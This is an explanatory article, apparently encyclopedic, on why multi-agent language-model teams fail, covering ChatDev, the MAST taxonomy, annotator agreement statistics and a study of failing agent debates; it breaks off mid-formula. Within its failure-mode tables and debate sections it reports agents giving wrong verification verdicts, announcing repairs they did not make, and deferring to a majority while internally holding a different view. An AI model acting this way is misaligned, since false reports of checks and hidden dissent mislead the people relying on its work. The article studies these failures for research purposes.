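# How and Why Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems Fail

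## How agent teams work and how their failures are labelled

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of programs, each running on a language model, that exchange messages to complete a task together. Developers began building many of these systems in 2023, at first mostly to write software, and later to solve mathematics problems, answer research questions and operate other programs. Many of the systems' attempts at these tasks failed. Since March 2025, researchers have been reading the records of those attempts and sorting the failures into named categories.

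### Agents, roles and handoffs

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) treat it as an agent once it has a prompt that sets its starting state, a record of the conversation so far, and a way to act on its surroundings, usually tools such as a code interpreter, though they acknowledge that researchers still dispute the formal definition. A team, or multi-agent system, is two or more agents that work on a task by exchanging messages.

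One example is ChatDev, an open-source system from 2023 modelled on a software company. *ChatDev* (2023), the paper that introduced it, divides the work into design, coding and testing. Cemri and colleagues describe five roles: a chief executive (CEO), a chief technology officer (CTO), a programmer, a reviewer and a tester. *Think-on-Process* (2024), which builds on ChatDev, lists seven, adding a chief product officer and a designer. Each role is little more than a paragraph of instructions. The CEO's prompt makes it responsible for decisions about the user's demands, and the reviewer's prompt tells it to find bugs and propose improvements. The same underlying model usually plays every role.

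Suppose a user asks ChatDev for a small puzzle game. The CEO and CTO agents first settle the design, such as the type of program and the programming language. The CTO then instructs the programmer, which writes the files. The reviewer reads the code without running it, and then the tester runs the program and reports errors. Each of these subtasks is a conversation between two agents. The instructor opens the conversation and states the goal, and the assistant does the work. The conversation ends when one of them writes an agreed closing phrase. ChatDev also prompts the assistant to ask for missing details before it answers, to guard against invented answers.

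The pair's output then goes to the next pair in a transfer called a handoff. In ChatDev, the handoff includes the solution to the subtask but not the whole conversation that led to it, so if the CTO rejects a layout, the tester won't learn why unless the design includes the reason.

ChatDev's software fixes the order of the conversations, so no agent has to decide who works next. Other teams have a lead agent, or orchestrator, that makes this decision, splits up the task, assigns the pieces and usually submits the result. In both arrangements, the software can log every message, tool call and tool result. An attempt at a task is called a run, and its log is called a trace. The traces that Cemri and colleagues read averaged over 15,000 lines of text.

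### Why builders expected teams to do better

Builders hoped agent teams would work well partly by analogy with human organisations and partly for engineering reasons. A prompt that covers only finding bugs can be more detailed than one that covers all of software development, and a builder can give different jobs to different models. Agents can also do independent pieces of work at the same time, as when five agents search five sets of documents.

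Another reason to use a team is that a model can take in only so much text at once, and material irrelevant to the current step can distract it. An agent with its own conversation record sees only what its part of the job requires. *DCFA* (2026), a paper on tracing failures to their origin, similarly presents the standard motive for teams as handling tasks that exceed the capabilities and token limits of a single model (tokens are the word fragments used to measure text length). Builders also expected agents to check each other's work, since an agent that did not write the code might catch an error that the writer missed.

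These advantages have drawbacks. The clearest comes from separate contexts, because an agent can use what another has found only if it receives that information in a message. Mutual checking can also fail, since a reviewer and a programmer that run on the same model may well miss the same things.

The measured results fell far short of the hope. Cemri and colleagues report failure rates of 41% to 86.7% across seven open-source systems. ChatDev, for example, produced a correct program for a third of the tasks in ProgramDev, a set of programming jobs that the same researchers assembled. These rates don't show which system is best, because the systems faced different benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Some wrote programs, while others worked on mathematics problems or operated simulated phone apps. A team that fails 80% of hard tasks may be better than one that fails 45% of easy ones.

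The failure rates also come from models of 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the rates don't estimate how often teams fail today. Nor does a failure rate alone show that the team structure is at fault, because a single agent might have failed the same tasks. Cemri and colleagues noted that the gains of teams over single agents were often minimal, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work by Xu and colleagues in which single agents, given the same tools and retrieved context, often matched or beat the teams at much lower cost. *DCFA* still describes brittle coordination and cascading errors in September 2026, though it relies on the earlier studies for this point.

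### One failed run, step by step

Someone has to read a run's trace to find out what happened in it, because a failure rate doesn't show this. An AppWorld episode that Cemri and colleagues print gives a fair idea of what this involves.

AppWorld is a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps, such as a phone's contact list or a music player, which an agent operates through each app's API, a fixed set of commands. The researchers turned AppWorld's standard single agent into a team. A supervisor, the lead agent, receives the user's request and holds the user's personal details and passwords. Under it works one agent for each app, with access to that app's documentation and commands. The app agents have instructions to ask the supervisor whenever something is unclear. The run then goes as follows:

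1. The supervisor needs some contact information. It tells the phone agent to log in to the phone app with the user's e-mail address as the username.
2. The phone agent reads the app's documentation, according to which the username is a phone number.
3. The phone agent does not pass this on. It tries the e-mail address anyway, and the app rejects the login.
4. The supervisor does not ask what format the app expects.
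5. The logins keep failing, and so does the task.

One message would have been enough. The supervisor had the user's details, and the phone agent had the rule.

The supervisor's choice of an e-mail address was not foolish, either. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) reproduces another AppWorld run, in which a single agent wants to log in to the payment app Venmo. It finds that the login command asks for a "username", tries the e-mail address from the user's profile, and gets in. An address that opens one app fails in another, which probably explains the supervisor's guess. The single agent had the profile and the command's requirements in one record, with nobody to inform. (Its run ended in failure all the same, through repeated failed API calls, so it is no advertisement for working alone.)

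The right username format is missing when the login happens, and Cemri and colleagues classify this failure as withheld information. They also point out that information can be missing for other reasons. If the phone agent had reported the format and the supervisor had carried on regardless, the label would be ignored input. If the report had arrived but later dropped out of the supervisor's record because the conversation outgrew the available space, the label would be lost context. An annotator can't distinguish these cases by the rejected logins alone and has to read the earlier messages. The right remedy also depends on which case occurred. A compulsory "login format" field in every message would address withholding, but not a supervisor that disregards the field.

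Even with the whole exchange in view, the failure is hard to fit under a single label. The supervisor failed to ask for clarification, the phone agent acted against what it had just read, and the team kept repeating a step that could not succeed. Retellings can also introduce errors. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of exceptions in agent workflows, files the same run under missing information but says the supervisor submitted the wrong logins. In the printed trace, the phone agent submitted them, so this small error shifts part of the blame from the phone agent to the supervisor.

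### From traces to a taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a method from sociology, to get from single cases like this one to a general list. Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced the method in 1967 as a way to build categories out of material such as interviews and field notes. Its main rule is that researchers do not begin with a list of what they expect to find.

The annotators begin with open coding. An annotator reads a trace and attaches a short description, called a code, to every passage where something goes wrong, such as "phone agent does not report username format". The annotator compares each new code with the existing ones, a practice known as constant comparison. Suppose a later trace contains a programmer agent that discovers a missing software library and never tells the tester. The annotator can merge this code with the first into something like "agent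 withholds information that another agent needs". If the programmer instead mentions the library and the tester ignores it, the case needs a separate code and definitions that distinguish the two. The annotators stop reading at saturation, when further traces yield no new codes. Six expert annotators took part in the study, which covered seven systems and more than 200 tasks. It produced a list of 14 failure modes called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST.

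Saturation is relative to what the annotators have read. More traces from the same seven systems may reveal no new kinds of failure, even if a different team design or a stronger model would. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a more recent taxonomy, acknowledges that its categories come from the datasets, models and orchestration styles in its own collection. That collection also includes only runs that ended in a wrong answer after several rounds of discussion, so it is useful for identifying which breakdowns occur in failed runs but not for estimating how many successful runs contain the same breakdowns.

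Researchers who label failures have to decide whether a run gets one label or several. *MASLab* (2025), a shared code base for many team designs, uses a single-label scheme to examine AgentVerse, a system in which a model must first recruit a set number of agents and list them in a set format. Each incorrect output is labelled as a wrong answer, a format error or something else. With a fairly small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, wrong answers made up 42.56% of the failures on the mathematics benchmark MATH, and format errors made up the remaining 57.44%. The researchers had picked an outlier to investigate, so these proportions are weak evidence about teams in general. Because each failure gets only one label, the shares add up to 100%. But a run that breaks on a format error never delivers an answer, so its label doesn't show whether the reasoning would have been right.

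MAST can assign several failure labels to the same trace. Each of the 1,642 records in *MAD*, its accompanying dataset, contains a full trace and 14 yes-or-no marks, one for each failure mode. The AppWorld run can therefore count as both withheld information and a failure to ask. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also allows several labels, because a failure can involve several interacting causes.

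Marking each failure mode yes or no for every run describes the traces more accurately, but it makes the statistics easier to misread. The percentages for the different modes may not add up to 100%, and a reader has to check whether "withheld information, 10%" means 10% of the runs or 10% of all the failures marked. The marks also don't show the order in which the failures happened.

### How far two annotators agree

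If two people read the same trace and mark different failures, the marks are not worth much. The obvious test is to count the traces on which they agree. For a rare failure that count is badly misleading, because two annotators who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure in these studies, corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

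Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own proportion of yeses and noes but assigned them to the traces at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

If annotators A and B each mark a rare failure mode in five of 100 traces, but only one of those traces is the same, then A alone marks four, B alone marks four, and neither marks the other 91. Their raw agreement is high, at 1 + 91 = 92 of the 100 traces. By chance, though, both would answer yes in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases and no in 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, for a total of 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Nearly all of the 92% agreement comes from traces that neither annotator marked, and they agree on only one of the nine traces that at least one of them marked.

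Two invented variations show how much depends on how common the failure is:

| 100 traces | Both yes | Only A | Only B | Neither | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failure | 1 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 92% | 90.5% | 0.16 |
| Common failure | 46 | 4 | 4 | 46 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Rare failure, B never marks it | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The top two rows both have eight disagreements and 92% agreement, but kappa is poor in one and very good in the other. In the bottom row, B could have agreed with A on 95 out of 100 traces without reading any of them.

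Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 for their human annotators. People could not read 1,642 traces of this length in a reasonable time, so the researchers gave most of the labelling to a judge model, a language model that reads a trace and fills in the 14 marks. They also used kappa to compare its marks with the human ones. Because the frequent modes supply most of the yeses, a single kappa over all 14 modes can be high even when agreement on a rare mode is no better than in the top row of the table.

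## The fourteen failure modes of MAST

Cemri and colleagues built MAST in two stages. People first identified the failure modes by reading about 150 traces, and a judge model then looked for those modes in a collection more than ten times as large. The systems, tasks and models in each collection affect every percentage in the taxonomy.

### How the list came about

In the first version, from March 2025, Cemri and colleagues chose five systems to study that differed in purpose and organisation, a practice that qualitative researchers call theoretical sampling. They gave each system tasks that suited its purpose rather than artificially hard ones. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, though MetaGPT passes the work along an assembly line of roles. HyperAgent repairs existing code, with a planner that directs a navigator, an editor and an executor. The other two were the AppWorld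 team and AG2. AG2 is a toolkit for building teams, and the researchers used it on mathematics problems.

Three of the annotators tested whether the draft definitions were clear enough to use by independently labelling the same five traces. They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.24. They then rewrote the definitions, splitting some modes and merging or deleting others, and labelled two new sets of five traces, with kappas of 0.92 and 0.84. The published figure of 0.88 is the average of those two scores, so it reflects ten traces labelled by people who had just revised the definitions together. Someone who has only the written definitions may well find them harder to apply.

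A diagram in the same version probably shows one of the drafts. It has 15 modes instead of 14, including "inefficient sequential execution" and "disruptive backtracking", which are not in the final list. It omits loss of conversation history, which is in the final list. The annotators decided that backtracking did not need its own label, and other annotators with the same traces might have decided otherwise.

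A judge model running on OpenAI's o1 then labelled the rest of the roughly 150 traces. People had read these traces to write the list, but the judge model produced most of the labels used to calculate even the first set of percentages.

For the larger collection, Cemri and colleagues added two systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus. Magentic-One, from Microsoft, has a lead agent that directs other agents specializing in web browsing, files and code. OpenManus is an open-source system for general tasks. The researchers recorded 30 runs from each of the seven systems, then added 1,432 more from four of them.

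| System | Tasks and models | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 | School mathematics (GSM-Plus): 30 runs on a GPT-4 model, 193 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Olympiad problems (OlympiadBench): 206 on GPT-4o. Multiple-choice exams (MMLU): 168 on GPT-4o-mini | 597 |
| MetaGPT | Programming (ProgramDev): 130 on GPT-4o, and 100 each on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b | 430 |
| ChatDev | Programming (ProgramDev): 130 on GPT-4o, and 100 each on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b | 330 |
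| Magentic-One | Questions that need web searches and files (GAIA): all on GPT-4o | 195 |
| AppWorld | Errands in simulated apps: all on GPT-4o | 30 |
| HyperAgent | Real bug reports from open-source projects (SWE-Bench Lite): all on a Claude 3 model | 30 |
| OpenManus | Programming (ProgramDev): all on GPT-4o | 30 |

AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev account for 1,357 of the 1,642 runs, or 83%. AppWorld, HyperAgent and OpenManus together account for 5%. A percentage for the whole collection therefore mostly reflects MetaGPT and ChatDev, which simulate software companies, and AG2, which was set up for mathematics. A failure could become twice as common in AppWorld without changing the overall percentage much.

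The mix of models is just as lopsided. The 400 runs on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b make up almost a quarter of the data. Both are open models specialised in code, and CodeLlama-7b was small and old even in 2025. The newest model in the collection is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025.

### Definitions and shares

The current version of MAST has three categories: system design issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. In the table below, the first digit of a mode's number gives its category. All the examples involve a team like ChatDev working on a chess program. Three come from runs that Cemri and colleagues describe: the wrong move notation, the product officer who takes over the chief executive's decisions, and the check that only compiles the code. The others are invented to keep the setting the same.

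| Failure mode | What the annotator looks for | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobeyed task specification | The team breaks a stated requirement of the task | The user asks for moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", and the game accepts only board coordinates | 11.8% |
| 1.2 Disobeyed role specification | An agent steps outside its role and behaves like another | The chief product officer settles the product's vision alone, which is the chief executive's job | 1.5% |
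| 1.3 Step repetition | Agents redo a finished step without need | The programmer writes out the same board-drawing file three times | 15.7% |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | Recent messages drop out of the record, and the agent carries on from an earlier state | The team agrees to leave out castling, and ten messages later the programmer asks whether to include it | 2.8% |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise that they should stop | The program passes its tests, and the agents go on congratulating each other until the message limit | 12.4% |
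| 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue starts again for no good reason | Halfway through the review, the technology officer introduces the project to the programmer afresh | 2.2% |
| 2.2 No request for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete instructions without asking | Told to "add a clock", the programmer picks five minutes a side | 6.8% |
| 2.3 Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | The agents spend the run on a history of famous openings | 7.4% |
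| 2.4 Withheld information | An agent has something another agent needs and does not pass it on | The reviewer notices that pawns can move backwards but reports only a spelling mistake | 0.85% |
| 2.5 Ignored input | An agent disregards what another has told it | The reviewer reports the pawn bug, and the programmer resubmits the same code | 1.9% |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its own stated reasoning | The programmer traces the bug to the pawn's rules and then edits the colour of the board | 13.2% |
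| 3.1 Premature termination | The team stops before it has met its goals or exchanged what it needs | The team submits the program before anyone has written the knight's moves | 6.2% |
| 3.2 Missing or incomplete check | Nobody checks the result, or the check leaves out something important | The reviewer confirms that the code compiles, and nobody tests the rules of chess | 8.2% |
| 3.3 Incorrect check | Someone checks the result and reaches the wrong verdict | The tester sees the game accept an illegal move and reports that all the rules work | 9.1% |

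Some of these modes are easy to confuse in a trace. An agent that loses part of its history usually carries on without noticing, whereas in a conversation reset the dialogue visibly starts over. Lost history can cause a reset, and then both labels may apply. Derailment differs from disobeying the task in that the agents are no longer attempting what the user requested. If the user asked for a chess program, agents that write one with the wrong notation have disobeyed the task, while agents that write a history of chess openings have derailed.

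An agent can fail at verification by checking too little or by misjudging what it checks. The compiled but untested chess program shows why checking too little is so common. Compilation proves only that the computer can read the code, and a program that lets a rook move diagonally still compiles. Cemri and colleagues found that a ChatDev chess program could pass such superficial checks and still contain errors that appeared when it ran. An agent that plays a test game but misreads the board has made an error of judgment, which more tests of the same kind would not fix.

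### What the percentages count

The 14 shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because each is a share of all the failures that the judge marked. For example, 15.7% of those failures were repeated steps. That figure doesn't measure how many runs contained a repeated step.

The first version's percentages make it possible to work out the difference. Every one of them corresponds to a whole number out of 382. Disobeyed task specifications, at 15.2%, would be 58 labels, and role violations, at 1.57%, would be six. With 151 traces in that version, 382 labels come to about 2.5 for each trace. A trace can receive each label only once, so the conversion is simple:

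share of runs = share of labels × average number of labels per run

By this calculation, disobeyed task specifications occur in about 38% of the runs (15.2% × 2.53). Withheld information makes up 6% of the labels and occurs in 15% of the runs. Reading the published figures as rates per run would underestimate every kind of failure by a factor of two and a half.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (January 2026), a paper on agents that use graphs to guide an investigation, applies MAST and reports the share of runs that contain an incorrect check. Among failed runs, the share was 66% on Gemini 3 Flash, 83% on Kimi K2 and 94% on GPT-OSS-120B. Among successful runs, it was 14%, 43% and 50%, respectively. MAST's own figure for incorrect checks, 9.1%, is a share of labels rather than runs and comes from different agents and tasks, so the two results don't conflict.

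The same paper also gives percentages for individual MAST modes, which it describes as prevalence across its own runs. It lists incorrect verification at 9.1%, which can't be a rate per run if the label appears in at least 14% of even the successful runs. The other figures, such as 6.8% for unasked questions and 7.4% for derailment, also match MAST's. They are most likely MAST's shares of labels carried over, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

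Repeated steps, mismatches between reasoning and action, failures to stop and disobeyed task specifications make up 53% of the labels in the MAST data. Agents overstepping their roles, withholding information or forgetting what was agreed account for only 5%, which is surprising because people often cite these modes when they describe what goes wrong in agent teams. A typical failed run in this collection is probably more like a program stuck in a loop than a badly run office.

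Withheld information may be rare in the labels because it seldom happens, though, or because the judge seldom notices it. A repeated step appears twice in the trace, but to find withheld information, the judge has to notice that an agent read something useful, that another agent needed it, and that no message between them mentioned it, in a trace that may run to thousands of lines. The rate also depends on which tasks are in the collection, because a team whose agents each read separate documentation has more to withhold than two agents discussing an equation. Withheld information fell from 6% of the labels in the first version to 0.85% in the current one, while AppWorld, which supplied the clearest example, went from about a fifth of the runs to under 2%.

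A failure mode with a small share of the labels can still have a large effect, because MAST counts each failure as one label regardless of severity. The AppWorld login failed because an agent didn't report the username format, whereas a run may repeat several steps and still succeed, losing only time and money.

### Three sets of figures

Papers that cite MAST give different percentages for its categories because the figures come from different versions of the MAST paper. Some citing papers don't mention that other figures exist.

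| | First version | Second version | Current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Five | Seven | Seven |
| Name of the first category | Specification and system design failures | Specification issues | System design issues |
| Share of the first category | 37.17% | 41.77% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 31.41% | 36.94% | 32.35% |
| Task verification | 31.41% | 21.30% | 23.5% |

The current column comes from adding up the modes. The first version also called the last category "task verification and termination" and the whole taxonomy MASFT.

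The proportions changed after the researchers added systems, tasks and models, so the rows are not evidence of a trend, such as verification failures becoming rarer during 2025. Some individual modes changed proportionally more than the categories. Failures to stop rose from 6.54% of the labels in the first version to 12.4% in the current one, and reasoning-action mismatches rose from 7.59% to 13.2%, while incorrect checks fell from 13.61% to 9.1%. Without the same runs labelled both times, we can't tell how much of the change comes from the runs and how much from the labelling.

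Even the reported failure rates depend on the version of the paper. In the first version, Cemri and colleagues reported rates from 15.2%, for AG2 on school mathematics, to 86.7%, for AppWorld. Later papers usually quote a range that begins at 41%.

The second set of figures has lasted the longest. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (June 2026) still gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, along with the name "specification issues" and a base of more than 200 traces. *Maat* (September 2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking what agents hand to each other, leaves out the frequencies of individual modes because the percentages in the latest version of MAST differ from those in earlier drafts. A builder comparing two papers' use of MAST first has to find out which version each one used.

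The old name has also lasted. Even Stoica (2026), a co-author of the paper, lists the first category as "specification issues" in his conference slides, although the abstract that Cemri and colleagues published at NeurIPS in 2025 calls it "system design issues". The category contains the same five modes under either name. Stoica also concludes that no category of failure dominates. That is a fair summary of the three totals, but the totals depend on where the boundaries between categories lie.

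### What a category's name can and cannot establish

The largest modes in the specification-issues category can occur even when instructions are clear, so the category's 42% share of failures doesn't show that clearer instructions could prevent that many. A team may repeat a finished step despite having good instructions. Even in the mode whose name best matches the category, disobeyed task specification, the team breaks a specification it was given. One team did not follow the user's format for entering chess moves, although the user's example, "Qd4", was unambiguous.

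Cemri and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities with the word game Wordle. They asked ChatDev for a standard version with a new five-letter word each day, and it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. They then explicitly asked for no fixed list and a new random word each day, but ChatDev used a fixed list again. This is decent evidence that, at least for this task, an unclear request was not the whole explanation. The researchers blamed how ChatDev's roles and workflow interpret the user's request. But the same underlying model played every role, so a model that is poor at following instructions could produce the same result.

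The name "System design issues" implies that the fault lies in something the builder chose, such as the roles, the memory or the stopping rule, rather than in the user's request. This is often plausible for lost history, because the software around the model determines how much of the conversation to keep. It is much less certain for repeated steps. The builder could have prevented the repetition by adding a counter that halts loops, but a better model might also have prevented it by noticing that it had already done the work. The trace contains only the repetition, so it doesn't show whether the design or the model was at fault.

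The annotators observed events in each run, sorted them into groups and named the groups. The first group's name changed from "specification" to "system design", but the traces stayed the same and no experiment had shown that design caused the failures. Cemri and colleagues believe that better models alone will not be enough, and they compare agent teams with organisations that fail even though their members are capable. They rightly present this as a conjecture, and the category totals cannot confirm it.

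Moving a single mode can also change the category totals substantially. MAST puts reasoning-action mismatch under inter-agent misalignment, but an agent can contradict its own reasoning with no other agent present. For example, a programmer working alone can decide that the pawn's rules are at fault and then change the board's colours. Moving this mode to system design would make that category dominant, raising it from 44% to 57% of the labels, and would lower inter-agent misalignment from 32% to 19%.

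The existing placement has some justification, because agents in a team often know of each other's work only through what each one announces. If the programmer announces a repair to the pawn's rules, the reviewer may look for a mistake in the repair without checking whether the repair was made. The mismatch then misinforms the rest of the team. It can therefore do more damage than it would with a single agent, but that doesn't show that the team caused it.

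Other modes in the category raise the same doubt. A single agent can drift off its task or guess at an unclear request instead of asking the user. Only withheld information and ignored input require a second agent by definition, and together they make up less than 3% of all the labels. So "a third of failures come from misalignment between agents" is a much stronger claim than the labels support. Some of the derailments and unasked questions surely began with a message from another agent, but we can't tell how many from the published shares.

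The MAST team later described the category more broadly than its name suggests. Cemri, Pan and Stoica include failures in how agents talk to each other or to the environment, and Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, which applies MAST to automated IT operations, uses the same wording. An agent that sends a bad command to a server has had trouble with its environment, though it might be the only agent in the system. The broader description covers the doubtful modes, but it makes "inter-agent" misleading as a label for all the modes in the category.

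MAST's treatment of stopping is odder. It classes ending too early as a verification failure and not knowing when to end as a design failure, yet one badly written stopping rule could produce both. If ChatDev's closing phrase is too easy to trigger, the pair stops before the work is done, and if the agents keep getting the phrase slightly wrong, they go on talking. The separation makes some sense, because a team that checked its work against the request might notice that the knight can't move and keep working. Still, to find out how often stopping goes wrong, a builder has to add figures from two categories, 12.4% and 6.2%, which together make up nearly a fifth of all the labels.

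A more recent objection is that some modes can occur only in certain teams. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that step repetition, lost history and conversation resets, which make up about a fifth of the MAST labels, require such a shared process and don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. The argument is persuasive for resets, since agents need a common conversation to restart. It goes too far for the other two, because an agent with a private record can lose part of it and can certainly repeat itself. Still, a team without a shared process needs a different list, and a low count on MAST's modes would not mean that it works well.

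### How the systems differ

The combined shares don't show how much the seven systems differ. Cemri and colleagues found that AppWorld fails most noticeably through premature termination and OpenManus through step repetition, while HyperAgent's failures involve both repeated steps and incorrect checks. A builder who relied on the overall figures would start with repeated steps in all three systems, which would probably be a mistake for AppWorld.

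The way the teams work may explain these failures. AppWorld's supervisor has no fixed series of phases to complete. It decides which app agent to call next and whether the errand is finished, so it can easily stop after a successful command when more are still needed. HyperAgent's planner sends its navigator and editor back into a large, unfamiliar codebase, where a second search for the same function may look like progress. The planner then has to judge whether a change fixes the reported bug, which is often hard for a human programmer too.

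These explanations are guesses, because the systems did different work. AppWorld handled everyday errands using GPT-4o, HyperAgent repaired software using a Claude model, and OpenManus wrote small programs. Any difference between AppWorld and HyperAgent could come from the team of agents, the task or the model. For example, perhaps any system would repeat itself when working on real bug reports.

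Thirty runs is also a small sample. Suppose premature termination appeared in 12 of a system's 30 runs, or 40%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%, even if the judge never made a mistake. A mode that stands out as clearly as early stopping does in AppWorld is probably a real feature of those runs. Smaller differences between the three systems with 30 runs each are not worth interpreting.

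ChatDev and MetaGPT allow a fairer comparison because both wrote programs for the same set of tasks on GPT-4o, with 100 runs each. MetaGPT had fewer design failures and fewer inter-agent failures than ChatDev, but more verification failures. ChatDev may have had fewer verification failures because it gives review and testing their own conversations. These extra conversations also give agents more opportunities to repeat a step, lose track of the discussion or fail to recognize when to stop, which may have contributed to ChatDev's other failures.

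## Failures in debating groups and between agents with different owners

MAST is based on teams of agents that divide one job into parts. Two studies from October 2026 look at other arrangements. In the first, several agents answer the same question and argue until they agree. Their most common failures only loosely match those in MAST. In the second, each agent works for a different person or company and keeps its files private. An agent in this arrangement should sometimes withhold information, which MAST counts as a failure.

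### A taxonomy of debates

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre and colleagues ran groups of agents, typically three, five or seven, on 7,300 task instances from eight datasets, which include medical exam questions, company accounts, ethical judgements and programming. In the introduction, they claim ten domains. The agents used open models ranging from the very small Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

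In a standard debate, each agent first answers alone and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. In every later round, it sees the other agents' previous answers, confidence and explanations, then keeps or changes its answer. The debate stops when all the agents agree. If they haven't agreed after five rounds, a moderator model picks the answer. In the programming tasks, agents instead write, review and edit code over several rounds.

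The groups got 3,543 of the 7,300 instances wrong. Without those that ended after a single round, 3,211 traces remained.

Unlike MAST's annotators, Pitre and colleagues started from six broad categories and used models to fill them in. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, summarised each trace and gave it three to eight short tags, each with evidence from the trace. Software merged near-duplicate tags, and the model sorted them into the six categories. Tags that fitted none of the categories were grouped by similar wording, and GPT-4.1-mini proposed a new label for each coherent group. The researchers removed redundant labels by hand and split any label with more than 600 entries.

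The examples in the table come from an invented debate in which three agents calculate a company's revenue growth. The correct answer is 12%, but two of the agents used the wrong year and got 14%.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | After an error or disagreement appears, the group fails to repair it or loses the better answer | One agent points out the wrong year, and the others go on using it | 94.9% |
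| Consensus and decision | The group settles on an answer, or drifts between answers, for poor reasons | The third agent switches to 14% because the other two chose it | 83.4% |
| Coordination | The roles, the moderator or the rules of the debate cause the failure or make it worse | The moderator picks 14% after the agents have exposed the error | 53.0% |
| Tool and evidence use | Agents fail to find, share or correctly read evidence | Nobody looks up the right year's revenue | 44.5% |
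| Reasoning and task understanding | An agent misreads the question or draws an invalid conclusion | An agent reports total revenue instead of growth | 43.3% |
| Communication | Agents fail to exchange or challenge each other's reasoning | An agent repeats its answer and gives no reasons | 14.2% |

These are shares of runs, not of labels as in MAST.

The paper gives two different counts of the finer labels. The main text gives 24 labels under the six categories and 11 more below those, while an appendix gives 11 and 26. The full list, in another appendix, has 26 labels, three of which divide into 11 more. The counts in the full list are almost certainly right, because they add up to 37, the number the researchers used when they evaluated the taxonomy's structure.

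The 94.9% for recovery failures is unsurprising, because a standard debate goes to a second round only if the agents disagree, and every debate in this collection ended with a wrong answer. Nearly any debate with both disagreement and a wrong final answer fits the definition of a recovery failure. The prompt that asked GPT-5.4-nano for tags also listed "premature consensus" and "failed recovery" as examples, which probably made the model use them more often.

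Under the finer labels, agents in 62.1% of the failed debates stuck to a wrong reading of the problem after a correction or a competing reading had appeared. In 59.6%, they reached premature consensus, agreeing too early or following the majority without checking the answer. Only 29 of the 3,211 debates showed poor information sharing, perhaps because the rules usually let every agent see what the others wrote.

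In 1,053 debates, agents agreed because others agreed. These cases count as premature consensus, and only one debate is labeled "sycophancy", so a reader who looked only for that label would greatly underestimate how often agents deferred to each other.

Three people also annotated each of 200 randomly chosen failed debates. They first described what had gone wrong without seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its finer labels. They then labelled the same debates using the taxonomy. Their Jaccard agreement (the number of labels they shared divided by the number that any of them used) was 0.82 for the six categories and 0.73 for the finer labels.

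The automatic labels reached an F1 score of 0.91 for the categories and 0.84 for the finer labels, measured against the labels that the annotators settled on. F1 combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the system found. Neither F1 nor Jaccard corrects for chance, which matters when some categories are this common. If the true frequencies are those in the table, a program that marked every category except communication on every debate would score about 0.77 without reading the debates. The automatic labels clearly do better, but their 0.91 should be compared with this baseline rather than with zero.

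### What changes in the second round

In the first round, when agents work alone, most errors are reasoning mistakes or misreadings of the question. The number of errors peaks in round 2, when agents first see each other's answers, and more of them concern consensus. Later rounds contain fewer new errors, but a larger share are failures to recover. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because agents can't follow a majority until they have seen each other's answers.

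However, other evidence suggests that the first exchange matters a great deal. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round of debate among model judges wipes out their disagreement. Once the other judges agree, a reliable outside vote has little effect. When the researchers replaced each judge's vote in turn with one from an execution check, the majority did not change in any of 2,037 instances.

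An agent that changes its answer may not have been persuaded. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examines the internal activity of agents that give way to a majority and reports that they still represent their original premise. The researchers first looked for an agent's own preference at the point where it states its answer, in a test where a coordinator had told it which letter to report. Their measurement ranked the preferred letter first in none of 1,000 cases. If the later result holds up, a count of agents that agree overstates how many the debate has persuaded.

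The agents' confidence is a poor guide to whether their group is right. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, average confidence in the last round was 89 out of 100 when the group was wrong and 93 when it was right. It had risen since the first round by 10.5 points in the wrong groups and 5.5 points in the right ones.

Groups that agreed after one round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds. But agents probably agree at once on easier questions, and the longer debates produced 61% of all the correct answers, so this gap isn't a reason to stop every debate after one round.

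### Which errors follow which

Pitre and colleagues also recorded when each error first appeared, to see whether some errors tend to follow others. They measured this with lift:

lift = how often the later error follows the earlier one / how often it appears after the same round in debates without the earlier one

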